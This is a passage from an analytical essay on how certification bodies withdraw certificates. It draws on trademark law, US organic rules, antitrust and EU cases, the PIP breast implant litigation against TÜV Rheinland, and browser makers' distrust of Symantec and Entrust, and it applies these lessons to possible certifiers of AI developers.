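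Cancellation is therefore more useful as a threat. A certifier whose income depends on its mark might restore one certificate to avoid a petition. The threat is more credible from a company that has given up on the certificate or from the Commission, since neither has anything to lose. The dancer in *Raskin* was in a similar position.

The rule also applies only to registered certification marks, and registration is voluntary. The statute refers to certifying "goods or services", so a certifier that attests to a developer's internal safety procedures could argue that it certifies a company, not a product. The developer would reply that the procedures are a quality of the AI service it sells.

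Section 14(5) would fit the facts well if a certifier withdrew its mark from that developer for lobbying against a bill, when the procedures still met the standard and the standard did not mention lobbying. If the certifier had published a rule against such lobbying and enforced it against everyone, the developer would have little to argue under the board's reasoning in the Swiss case.

### Organic farms

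The American organic food programme restricts what certifiers may ask for. As both scheme owner and accreditation body, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) writes the standard and accredits the private and state-run certifiers that inspect farms and food companies.

A certifier may also have its own logo, but the federal regulation *General requirements for accreditation* (eCFR) prohibits it from making farms use that logo as a condition of certification. The certifier also may not require farming practices beyond the federal rules before it lets a certified farm use the logo, except where the department has approved stricter rules for a state. For instance, it could not reserve its logo for dairy farms with fewer than 100 cows.

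The same regulation requires a certifier to certify every qualified applicant in its field, as far as its staff can manage, regardless of the applicant's size or whether it belongs to an association. It also prohibits certifiers from excluding anyone because of religion or political beliefs, among other characteristics. Such a rule would have helped Conforti, the baker in Ashdod. A similar rule for AI would at least give a developer a strong argument against losing its certificate over lobbying, although the developer would have to establish that a company can hold political beliefs.

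Under eCFR's *Noncompliance procedure for certified operations*, withdrawing a farm's certificate begins with a written notice after an inspection or investigation finds a problem. The farm can rebut the finding or correct the fault by a stated date. If it resolves the problem, the certifier must confirm this in writing, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2005). If it does not, the certifier sends a second notice proposing to suspend or revoke the certificate for all or part of the farm.

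The farm then has 30 days to ask in writing for mediation, as CustomsMobile's *Mediation* sets out, but the certifier can refuse. If mediation fails, the 2005 rules give the farm another 30 days to appeal. Appeals go to the USDA, or to the state if it runs its own organic programme, whereas under the ISO standards a certificate holder appeals to the certifier. The certifier issues the suspension or revocation only if the farm has failed to correct the fault, settle the dispute or appeal, so a farm that contests the proposal can keep selling its crops as organic.

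According to LegalFix, a certifier that has reason to believe a violation was wilful can skip the first notice and go straight to the proposal. It still cannot skip the appeal. The resulting delay is tolerable for organic food, because the main harm to misled buyers is that they overpay. It would be harder to accept if a developer remained certified as having adequate safeguards against its model helping someone build a weapon after the certifier had found that it lacked them.

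The USDA can start proceedings against a farm if the certifier fails to act, and it can suspend or revoke the certifier's accreditation, according to FindLaw's copy of the rules. If a farm surrenders its certificate after receiving a proposal to revoke it, the certifier accepts the surrender but continues the revocation process, according to a USDA flow chart. The next certifier the farm applies to can then learn what happened.

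These protections depend on a detailed public standard, which took more than a decade to write. Fromer reports that many shoppers still think "organic" means that food contains no pesticide residue or comes from a small family farm, when the standard governs how farmers and processors produce the food. Critics also say that parts of the standard are out of date. An AI standard that took ten years to agree would describe obsolete models, so a government that copied the organic programme would need a much faster way to revise the rules.

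### A gas heater without gas

Section 14(5) applies whether or not a company needs the mark. In competition law, that need matters a great deal.

The American Gas Association, a trade body, tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners, which made gas heaters, did not get the seal for its burner. In its complaint, published by Applied Antitrust (1958), the company alleged that the tests were arbitrary and that some of its competitors and two gas utilities were represented on the committee that decided which burners passed. The utilities would not supply gas for a burner without the seal, so a household that bought a Radiant heater would have had no gas to run it.

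Radiant sued the association and ten of its members under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It sought three times its losses, as American competition law allows. The lower courts dismissed the case, partly because it concerned only one manufacturer and the public could still buy plenty of other heaters. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co* (1961), holding that an agreement to deny gas to Radiant's customers was unlawful even if the victim was a single small company.

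The court was deciding only whether Radiant could go to trial, so it assumed the allegations were true. The agreement to refuse gas was also central to the ruling. If the association had only withheld its seal and the utilities had kept supplying everyone, Radiant could have tried to persuade customers that its heater was safe anyway.

### A letter about boilers

A competitor can also use a standards body without the body's leaders knowing. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers, which most American states had made law by the 1970s. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler runs low on water. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, but a smaller company, Hydrolevel, began to win customers with a version that included a time delay.

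A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to ASME about time delays, and the chairman then prepared the answer. The answer, sent on ASME's letterhead, implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers.

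In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable, although the society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. Customers believed the letter because it came from ASME, and only ASME could stop its volunteers from misusing its name. The court hoped liability would give such bodies a reason to stop this misuse.

ASME's opinion about what the code meant was enough to hurt Hydrolevel's sales, since few people would buy a boiler part that seemed to break the law. Hydrolevel never had a certificate for ASME to withdraw. A similar problem could arise with AI standards, because the people who know most about testing frontier models often work for the companies that make them. A certifier can hardly do without their advice, but it can keep them out of decisions about competitors.

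### An expelled member

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court explained when an expulsion breaks competition law. Northwest was a buying cooperative owned by about 100 office supply shops. In 1978 its members voted to expel one of them, Pacific, without giving it a reason, notice or a hearing. Pacific argued that the expulsion was a boycott and therefore automatically illegal.

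The court disagreed, holding that expulsion is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something a business needs to compete. Otherwise a court must weigh the actual effects on competition, which is much slower and harder for the plaintiff. Pacific had not shown that it needed Northwest. It could still buy from Northwest at the same prices as members, and lost only its share of the cooperative's annual profits.

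The lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal either. It might have under California's fair procedure doctrine, but federal competition law addresses the effect on the market. Under federal law, a developer that lost its certificate without warning would still have to show that it could not compete without one.

### Copper fittings in Germany

A similar question arose under European Union law. Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings that join water pipes. DVGW, a private German association for the gas and water industry, certified them in 2000. It later introduced a test in which the rubber seal had to withstand hot water for 3,000 hours. Fra.bo did not submit a report on this test, and DVGW cancelled the certificate in 2005.

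Fra.bo argued that the cancellation restricted the free movement of goods between EU countries. The treaty rule on goods had traditionally bound governments, but in July 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that it also applied to DVGW, which was not a government. European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) outlines the court's reasons. German law treated fittings certified by DVGW as compliant, and DVGW was in practice the only body that could certify them. A manufacturer could ask an independent expert to assess its fittings instead, but the court did not consider this practical. The court also noted that almost all German customers bought only certified fittings.

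Fra.bo could therefore lawfully sell its fittings in Germany but had hardly any buyers. Locatelli (2007), a member of the European Parliament, had complained to the European Commission in *Obstacles posed by a German certification body to free competition in fittings* that DVGW had a monopoly and that German regulations made its marks seem compulsory.

The new test concerned how long a fitting would last, so DVGW had a relevant ground for cancelling the certificate. EU law goes further than the American trademark rule because it may require the certifiers it covers to justify a standard as well as apply it equally. A certifier can defend a strict test, for example, if the test protects public health and a milder one would not be enough. Plaia notes that the appeal court in Düsseldorf applied the ruling when the case returned to it in August 2013.

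Schepel (2013), in *The New Approach to the New Approach*, argues that this ruling and a regulation from the same year radically changed the EU's system of technical standards, probably unintentionally. But the holding, as van Leeuwen (2013) quotes it, is narrower. It covers a private certifier when national law treats the products it certifies as compliant and this makes other products harder to sell.

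### If there is one AI certifier

Radiant, Hydrolevel and Fra.bo had strong claims because they could not realistically sell without approval, while Pacific's claim was weak because it could still sell without it. An AI developer would be closest to Radiant's position if the main cloud computing companies agreed to host only models with a particular certificate. Some of those companies develop frontier models themselves. If their staff also sat on the certifier's committee, a developer that lost its certificate could make almost the same allegations as Radiant did.

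The claim would be much weaker if each cloud company had decided independently to require the certificate, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. The developer would be shut out just as completely, and might turn to section 2, which deals with monopolies. Fromer points out that section 2 requires anticompetitive conduct as well as monopoly power, and that certifiers fit awkwardly into the law because they do not usually sell anything in the market they damage.

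Competition law may not cover every revocation made on grounds unrelated to the certification. A certifier that withdraws a certificate to help a developer's competitor has harmed competition in the usual sense. If it does so because it dislikes the developer's politics, the developer may suffer the same harm, but a court could well find that competition law does not cover it. Most of these claims require a sole certifier's power over the developer, but that power is not enough to win them.

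EU law might help the developer more, since Fra.bo did not have to prove a conspiracy. The developer would need to show that national law treated certified models as compliant and that the certifier had no practical rival. Access to an AI model over the internet is probably a service rather than a good, but Plaia explains that the EU's courts had already applied the other free-movement rules to private bodies. The freedom to provide services benefits companies established in the EU, so an American developer would probably have to sue through a European subsidiary. The certifier would then have to justify the withdrawal, and lobbying seems unlikely to justify it if the developer's safety procedures were sound.

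### If there are several

If customers accept certificates from several bodies, a developer that loses its certificate from one can apply to another. Most claims under competition law would then fail, but the developer would have less need of them. Fromer quotes a restaurant owner who said he had dropped the Orthodox Union and moved to a smaller kosher certifier.

But a market can have several certifiers and little competition. The Orthodox Union has between half and nearly three-quarters of the American market for certified kosher products, depending on the measure, and Jezebel's owners changed the restaurant's name to get the Orthodox Union's mark even though they already had a rabbi. Fromer explains that such a lead lasts because a new certifier needs a reputation and trained inspectors before anyone will pay for its mark, and because a mark becomes more valuable as more companies use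 it. Changing certifiers also takes the holder time and money. A developer that had to repeat its first audit could spend months without a certificate.

Other certifiers might also refuse the developer because the first one had, as other insurers refused Dr Potvin. The organic programme's information-sharing rules reduce this risk. Certifiers must give each other information that is credibly needed to certify, decertify or investigate a business, but the duty covers only information about compliance. If AI certifiers had to pass on the actual reason for a withdrawal, the next certifier could take a failed safety test seriously and ignore a quarrel over lobbying.

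The opposite risk is that developers choose whichever certifier is most lenient. The Cato Institute, which favours private regulation, argues that competing on reputation has made American kosher certifiers more reliable, as they have invested in training, ethical codes and better checks. This works when customers care about the standard and can find out which certifiers apply it badly. Observant Jews follow such matters closely, but companies buying AI services may not, especially if a weak safety audit mainly endangered other people.

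Italian builders that want public contracts need a certificate from one of several private certifiers, and Italy fixed a minimum fee. Sanchez-Graells explains in *CJEU rubber stamps Italian minimum tariffs for certification in public procurement* that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that such a minimum was allowed if it was proportionate. Lexgo adds that the court did not regard the certifiers as having exclusive rights, because they all had the same powers and new ones could enter the market. A minimum fee stops certifiers from shortening audits to offer the lowest price, but they can still attract clients by being easy to satisfy, so someone has to check their work, as the USDA does for organic food.

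## Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland: a certificate that stayed in force too long

Withdrawing a certificate too late can injure people who have never heard of the certifier. A French manufacturer began filling breast implants with a silicone gel that was not in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier separate from TÜV NORD, kept the manufacturer's certificates in force for more than seven years after that, and suspended them only after a French regulator had found the gel.

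The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), needed the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European Union requirements. For the riskiest medical devices, manufacturers can use the mark only after a check by a *notified body*, a certifier that a national government has designated for this work. Manufacturers choose their own notified body, and PIP chose TÜV.

### The gel in the file and the gel in the implants

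*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, sets out the dates. TÜV first approved PIP's quality system (its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants) in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. When the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP also had to submit the design itself. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified the design 19 days later. The design specified a gel from the American manufacturer Nusil.

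By then, PIP had been using another gel for over a year. Criminal investigators dated the start of the fraud to October 2002, the month TÜV renewed its approval of PIP's quality system. The substitute was a cheap industrial silicone, according to EFE, the Spanish news agency.

On 16 and 17 March 2010, inspectors from AFSSAPS, France's health product safety agency, visited PIP and found that many implants did not contain the Nusil gel. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. After the fraud came to light at the end of March, TÜV suspended the certificates and later withdrew them, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants*. Withdrawal must have had little effect, because PIP was already closing. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

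Press reports disagree about how many women were affected. FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit* gives more than 400,000 in 68 countries. W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026) reports that nearly half a million implants were sold between 2001 and 2010 and that 84% of production went to 64 other countries. If most women received a pair, half a million implants would have gone to far fewer than 400,000 women.

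### What the auditors saw

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. These details come from a German patient's lawsuit, as recorded in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). The judgment also states that TÜV never inspected business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

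The French courts had more evidence, including what the auditors told criminal investigators. The courts found that the auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009. The auditors described checking the supply of raw materials as one of the first steps in a surveillance audit.

Advance notice of audits let PIP prepare. Its employees hid the unapproved gel only when they learned that an audit was coming. The company also deleted purchases of that gel from its computer records, and it gave the auditors design files, batch records and manufacturing instructions that described the approved gel.

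But PIP did not falsify its records of the Nusil gel. They showed that purchases had fallen sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. An auditor who compared these two figures would have had good reason to return unannounced or to ask Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds. PIP bought many materials, including other Nusil silicones, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to separate out one gel and one product, then allow for old stock and cancelled orders. That argument is fair for a small shortfall. It is less convincing for a year in which PIP bought none of the gel, when the auditor could reasonably have started by asking the purchasing manager.

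A quality-system certificate is weak evidence about a product if the auditor sees only what the company has prepared. PIP's manuals could describe the approved process correctly while its factory followed another one. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that AI companies hold have the same limit. However, TÜV's auditors also had access to PIP's genuine purchasing records. Surprise visits would have exposed the gel, and a careful reading of those records might have done so too.

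### When a certifier has to investigate

Elisabeth Schmitt, the German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices.

Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that TÜV's contract was with PIP and did not include patients, and that TÜV's role was to establish whether PIP could sell its products, not to protect the people who used them. It also thought announced visits were enough unless there was reason for suspicion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what Directive 93/42, the law on medical devices, required of a notified body.

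In February 2017, the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. The directive said only that a notified body "may" visit unannounced, so several parties had argued that such measures were entirely optional.

The court disagreed, because another provision required a notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate, in proportion to the problem, if the manufacturer no longer met the requirements and did not correct this. A notified body could not do so if it was free to ignore evidence. The judges therefore held that it had a "duty to be alert". Once evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate could remain in force.

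A weakness of the ruling is that a certifier must investigate only when it has evidence of a fault, but that evidence may be in records it has no general duty to open. A certifier that reads as little as possible could therefore face less liability than one that reads widely and misses something. Reading more worked against TÜV in France. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019), the Cour de cassation reasoned in 2018 that TÜV should have investigated further because its side had said that it checked PIP's raw material records.

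*Schmitt* also left compensation to national law. The EU court agreed that the directive existed to protect patients, but found that it did not itself give them a right to compensation from a careless certifier. National law must treat such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and must not make them impossible to win in practice.

### Thirteen years of French rulings

French courts have twice overturned rulings on TÜV's liability. In November 2013, the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable after about 1,600 women and several distributors sued (DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013)). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in July 2015, reasoning that TÜV could not have known what PIP had hidden (Shine's *Court reverses ruling in silicone implants case*). Hundreds of women had to return money they had already received (Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety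 body in breast implant scare* (2015)). The Cour de cassation overturned the appeal court's ruling in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris.

Meanwhile, the Toulon court had awarded more than 20,000 other women an advance of €3,000 each, about €60 million in total (DW's *PIP breast implants*). In February 2021, the appeal court in Aix, which had cleared TÜV six years earlier, upheld these awards for 13,456 women. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the model TÜV had certified (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's press release *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

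In May 2021, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found that TÜV's poor supervision had helped keep unsafe implants on the market. It limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

On 25 May 2023, the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had been negligent. The court in Aix had relied partly on other warnings, such as an American refusal in 2000 to approve the implants and reports of ruptures. TÜV objected that nobody had told it of the American decision, and that PIP's rupture rate had stayed close to other manufacturers' until late 2009. The Cour de cassation did not need to settle these objections, because it considered the mismatch between gel and implants sufficient to show negligence. It therefore did not decide how many complaints or ruptures would have obliged TÜV to investigate.

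The Cour de cassation did reject the dates set by the appeal court in Aix, which had made TÜV responsible for implants that carried the CE mark from April 2001. The fraud did not begin until late 2002, and by the Aix court's own reasoning, TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent this question and the compensation claims to the appeal court in Lyon. Women who received their implants before the 2004 audit will probably find it harder to blame TÜV, since it had not yet had a chance to see the figures.

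*Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that the same court held in two further rulings in 2024 that the certifier could be liable. Compensation has also risen. An appeal ruling gave 13 women an average of €16,555 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). On 29 January 2026, the Toulon court set final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each for 371 women, 341 of them British. Their lawyer told EFE that he expected a series of similar decisions over the next two years.

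TÜV has done much better in courts outside France. By TÜV Rheinland's own count in November 2023, more than 240 German decisions had dismissed claims against it, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected them. National law explains part of the difference, and the evidence may explain some of it too. The German judges in Schmitt's case saw no sign that should have made TÜV suspicious, whereas the French judges found one in the purchasing records.

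### "Not its role to track down the fraud"

TÜV has maintained that it was "not its role to track down the fraud", according to *Breast Implant Victims Receive Positive Judgment After 10-Year Battle*, an article by Pogust Goodhead, a law firm that acts for some of the women. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that the rules required the company to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. The French criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud and sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

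There are good reasons for this position. Auditors can't search a factory as the police can, and treating every document as a possible forgery would make audits very slow and expensive. A certifier that had to compensate every victim of its clients' lies would in effect be insuring those clients, and would raise its fees to match or turn away manufacturers whose products could injure many people. The German appeal court also worried that a duty to third parties would extend a certifier's liability indefinitely.

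The French courts found that TÜV had missed an obvious discrepancy in records that PIP had not falsified, during a check that TÜV's own auditors called routine. They did not require TÜV to guarantee PIP's honesty. The criminal and civil rulings are consistent, because PIP could deceive TÜV about the hidden gel while TÜV was also careless in checking the records. Patients and surgeons could not compare the records themselves. A representative of Italian cosmetic doctors said they had been "tricked by a product that carried the CE label".

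The certifiers' reply is therefore a persuasive argument against making them detect every fraud, but a weak one against a duty to follow up an anomaly. Liability for ignoring anomalies also gives a certifier a financial reason to pursue them even at the risk of losing a client. It could, however, lead a nervous certifier to suspend certificates over rumours. The directive offered some protection against this, since it required any suspension or withdrawal to be proportionate and allowed the manufacturer to correct the problem.

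### Unannounced audits

Under the old directive, notified bodies could visit unannounced but apparently seldom did. In a recommendation reproduced by Lexaris, the European Commission noted the "absence of established practice for unannounced audits" and gave guidance on how to conduct them.

The EU replaced the directive with the Medical Device Regulation in 2017. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the PIP case heavily influenced the new law. As adopted, the regulation requires a notified body to visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years. During the visit, it must test a sample of devices, or of material from the production line, against the approved documentation. For devices in the highest risk class, it must also, where appropriate, compare the materials a manufacturer has bought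 with the devices it has made. TÜV could have exposed PIP in 2004 by making that comparison.

The regulation also puts the certifiers under closer supervision. National authorities must assess the notified bodies in their country at least once a year, and experts from the Commission and other member states help examine a certifier before it is designated.

Five years is still a long time between surprise visits. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so auditors following this rule would probably have visited at least once during it, but PIP might have sold tens of thousands of implants before they arrived.

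## Web browsers and certificate authorities: withdrawing trust in stages

TÜV could have suspended PIP's certificates in 2004 without much harm to anyone but PIP, since surgeons could have bought other implants. A large certificate authority is much harder to remove, because thousands of websites that did nothing wrong can stop working on the same day if a browser maker suddenly withdraws its approval. Since 2017, browser makers have learned to withdraw approval gradually.

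### Who approves whom

To check that it has reached a bank's website and not an impostor's, a browser relies on a *certificate authority*. The bank proves to the authority that it controls its web address, and the authority issues a digital certificate that ties the address to the bank's cryptographic key. The browser accepts the certificate if it traces back to an authority on the browser's own list, and otherwise shows a full-page warning.

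This list is called a *root store*. Mozilla maintains the one in Firefox, and Google maintains the one in Chrome, except on iPhones, where Apple's rules prevent Chrome from using it. Websites can't choose their visitors' browsers, so few will buy certificates from an authority that is missing from any major list.

Browser makers approve the certificate authorities that approve websites. A browser maker's job resembles that of an accreditation body, because the authorities are themselves certifiers. The holders in these cases are Symantec and Entrust, two certificate authorities that lost the browser makers' approval.

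Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) sets out what an authority must do to stay on Chrome's list. An authority must follow the Baseline Requirements, which are rules agreed in an industry group called the CA/Browser Forum, and pass an outside audit every year. It must also report every failure on a public website, however harmless it seems. Authorities also enter most new certificates in public logs, so outsiders can look for faults without visiting or asking permission. TÜV's auditors announced their visits to PIP and had no similar independent way to check it.

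### DigiNotar: removal within days

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's addresses. Someone used that certificate to spy on Gmail users, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion in July but did not warn the browser makers. When the fraud became public at the end of August, they removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, so browsers rejected its existing certificates as well as any new ones. The company went bankrupt in September.

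The browser makers had little choice but to remove DigiNotar, because the company could not say for certain which false certificates existed. But the removal also harmed honest websites. The Dutch government used DigiNotar for some of its online services, and Microsoft delayed the removal in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request.

### Symantec: 127 certificates or 30,000

Symantec was a much larger authority, and Tune The Web's *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec* ranks it among the largest in the world. It also sold certificates under other brands, such as VeriSign and GeoTrust. After an earlier incident, Google (2015) had told it to undergo an outside security audit.

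On 19 January 2017, a post on a public Mozilla mailing list questioned some of Symantec's certificates. The resulting investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security problems at these organisations, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017).

In March, Google announced that the known problem had grown with each round of questions, from 127 certificates to at least 30,000. It proposed that each new version of Chrome reject more of Symantec's older certificates. According to a summary by SANS, a security training organisation, the version due in June 2017 would accept certificates up to 33 months old, the next version up to 27 months and the one after that up to 21. Chrome would also stop giving special treatment to Symantec's "Extended Validation"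 certificates, for which an authority checks the legal identity of the company behind a website.

Symantec called Google's claims "exaggerated and misleading" and complained that Google had singled it out, TechTarget reported. It insisted that the correct number was 127, the number of certificates it had identified as faulty. Google counted all 30,000 certificates issued by organisations whose checks it could no longer rely on. Google's number was the better measure of the risk, since a certificate that nobody checked properly may be false without anyone knowing. But it was easy to misread as a count of proven errors, which Google had not shown.

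Negotiations followed, partly in public. In April, Markham (2017), who worked on Mozilla's root programme, let Symantec propose its own remedy because Mozilla had done the same for another authority, WoSign. In May, Markham described a conversation among Symantec, Google and Mozilla, and asked anyone who wanted further demands to explain why those demands were "necessary and proportionate". The final plan in July gave websites more time. Google had first proposed to start in August 2017 and Mozilla in late 2017, but they settled on April 2018 for the first large group of existing certificates.

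| Chrome version | Planned release | Symantec certificates that Chrome rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | Early 2018 | Those issued from the old systems after 1 December 2017 |
| 66 | 17 April 2018 | Those issued before 1 June 2016 |
| 70 | 23 October 2018 | Nearly all others from the old systems |

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from the project that develops Chrome's code, describes Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 as the most at risk, which is why Chrome stopped trusting them before newer ones. Websites still had to replace certificates before they expired, and those that renewed from Symantec's old systems in autumn 2017 had to do so again within about a year.

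The plan allowed Symantec to keep its customers if an independent company issued the certificates while Symantec rebuilt its systems. Symantec chose a competitor, DigiCert, to issue them, then decided to sell it the whole certificate business instead of rebuilding. The browser makers took more than a year to withdraw their approval completely, but Symantec began to leave the business within weeks of the final plan.

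### Entrust: small faults and repeated promises

*Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) describes Entrust as one of the oldest certificate authorities. Its troubles in 2024 began when about 26,668 of its certificates were found to lack a required link to a document describing its practices. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*, Entrust argued that the missing link did not affect security. At first it kept issuing certificates without the link and proposed changing the rule.

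Under the Baseline Requirements, Entrust had five days to revoke the faulty certificates. By 1 May it had revoked only 55% of them, and it blamed the delay partly on its customers' circumstances. It had been slow with other faults as well.

Entrust was probably right that the missing link put nobody in danger. But the five-day deadline tests whether an authority could replace its certificates quickly in an emergency. If it cannot do so after a clerical error, it is unlikely to manage after a thief steals its customers' keys. Entrust maintained that it could meet the deadline, though it had explained that only a few employees were allowed to start a revocation.

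Mozilla told Entrust that the faults had been "relatively minor initially" and that Entrust's poor response had made them much worse. After similar mistakes in 2020, Entrust had promised not to decide against revoking faulty certificates again, to plan to meet the deadlines and to encourage customers to automate replacement. Mozilla asked for a detailed report by 7 June, with measurable targets. In the public discussion, Mike Shaver, one of Entrust's critics, compared the report with the 2020 promises and found that it repeated several of them. Entrust planned to start educating customers about the rules by the end of July 2024, four years after it had promised to tell them about its duty to revoke.

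On 27 June, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates. Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, gave reasons including wilful violations of the rules, incomplete reports and more than six years of similar responses to incidents. Mozilla reached the same conclusion a month later. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, explained that Entrust's new commitments were "not meaningfully different" from the ones it had broken.

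By the time Mozilla announced its decision, Entrust had arranged to check applicants on behalf of another authority, SSL.com, which would issue the certificates and be responsible for any mistakes. By January 2025, Entrust was also reselling certificates from a third authority, Sectigo, which was acquiring Entrust's certificate business. A Sectigo representative stressed in *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025) that Sectigo was not taking over Entrust's staff, systems or place in the root stores.

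### A pattern of failures as a ground

None of Entrust's faults would have justified removal on its own, and Google relied on their combined effect. Rabbi Mesas made a somewhat similar argument in *Raskin*, that an owner who breaks one religious rule may break others. But the Jerusalem rabbinate treated dancing as evidence that a kitchen might not be kosher, whereas Google and Mozilla used past failures to revoke certificates to predict future ones. The browser makers' inference is much safer, and it stays within what the approval is supposed to attest.

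Some of Google's other reasons are harder to measure. Dickson criticised Entrust for failing "to accept accountability or responsibility", but an authority cannot know in advance how much contrition a browser maker expects. Entrust's broken promises were better evidence, because they were in writing and anyone could check whether Entrust had kept them. A certifier that wants to rely on a pattern of behaviour should therefore ask for specific commitments early, as Mozilla did in 2020.

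### How the cut-off date worked

Entrust's existing certificates kept working until they expired. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) set Chrome's cut-off for new certificates at the end of 11 November 2024, and Mozilla chose 30 November. Apple chose 15 November, according to DigiCert, which competed with Entrust for customers. Chrome shows a warning if a certificate's earliest timestamp from a public log is later than the cut-off. Website certificates could last at most 398 days at the time, so the last ones issued before Mozilla's cut-off would expire by 2 January 2026. Mozilla could then remove Entrust from its list without breaking any website.

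A website with an Entrust certificate didn't have to do anything until renewal, when it would buy from another authority. Entrust lost its new sales almost immediately, so most of the cost fell on the company at fault. RSPO similarly tried to protect IOI's customers by letting IOI deliver certified oil already in its tanks.

A cut-off date also makes the threat of removal more credible. Without one, a browser that removed a large authority would suddenly block a large share of the web, which would drive users to its competitors or teach them to ignore warnings. Large authorities could count on browser makers to avoid this, so they had less reason to fear them. Google kept some leverage after announcing the cut-off by warning Entrust that it might act sooner if Entrust broke the rules in the meantime.

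Ayer points out in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that Mozilla's version of the method relies on the issue date the authority writes on the certificate, which a dishonest authority could backdate. Chrome avoids most of this problem by using the logs' timestamps. Ayer also found that a lot of other software copies Mozilla's list but mishandles the cut-off. Most of that software would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, and some would reject both old and new ones. He therefore advised Entrust's customers to switch before the cut-off, especially if they ran mail servers or other services that people reach without a browser.

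Ayer thinks a cut-off suits an authority that is "not immediately dangerous". It would have been useless against DigiNotar, because the false certificates already existed and would have kept working. Symantec's case fell between these two, so Google stopped trusting new certificates first, then the riskiest old ones, and finally the rest. A certifier considering a cut-off should therefore ask whether what it has already approved is still safe. For AI, that would include models already in use.

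### From sanction to routine

Google used the same method in 2025 against two smaller authorities, Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and NetLock in Hungary. It gave public notice on 30 May (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025), and Chrome rejected certificates that either authority issued after 31 July. They had two months' notice, while Entrust had more than four. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* compares the case to earlier ones and quotes Google's reason, "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year".

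Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) makes a cut-off date the normal way to phase out an authority or a practice. Google now uses cut-off dates against authorities that have done nothing dishonest. For example, it wants each entry in Chrome's list to serve only website certificates, not other uses such as secure email. In *Google Chrome Root Removal*, DigiCert told customers that Chrome would remove three of its entries on 1 July 2026 because of this rule, but that certificates issued earlier would work until they expired. DigiCert remained an approved authority.

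On 10 July 2026, Google told the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional that it was breaking the same rule. Firmaprofesional responded with a public incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (2026). The policy sets the cut-off for such violations at 90 days after Google detects them, so an authority knows what it must correct and by when. Entrust had no comparable threshold for how many broken promises Google would tolerate.

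### "At its sole discretion"

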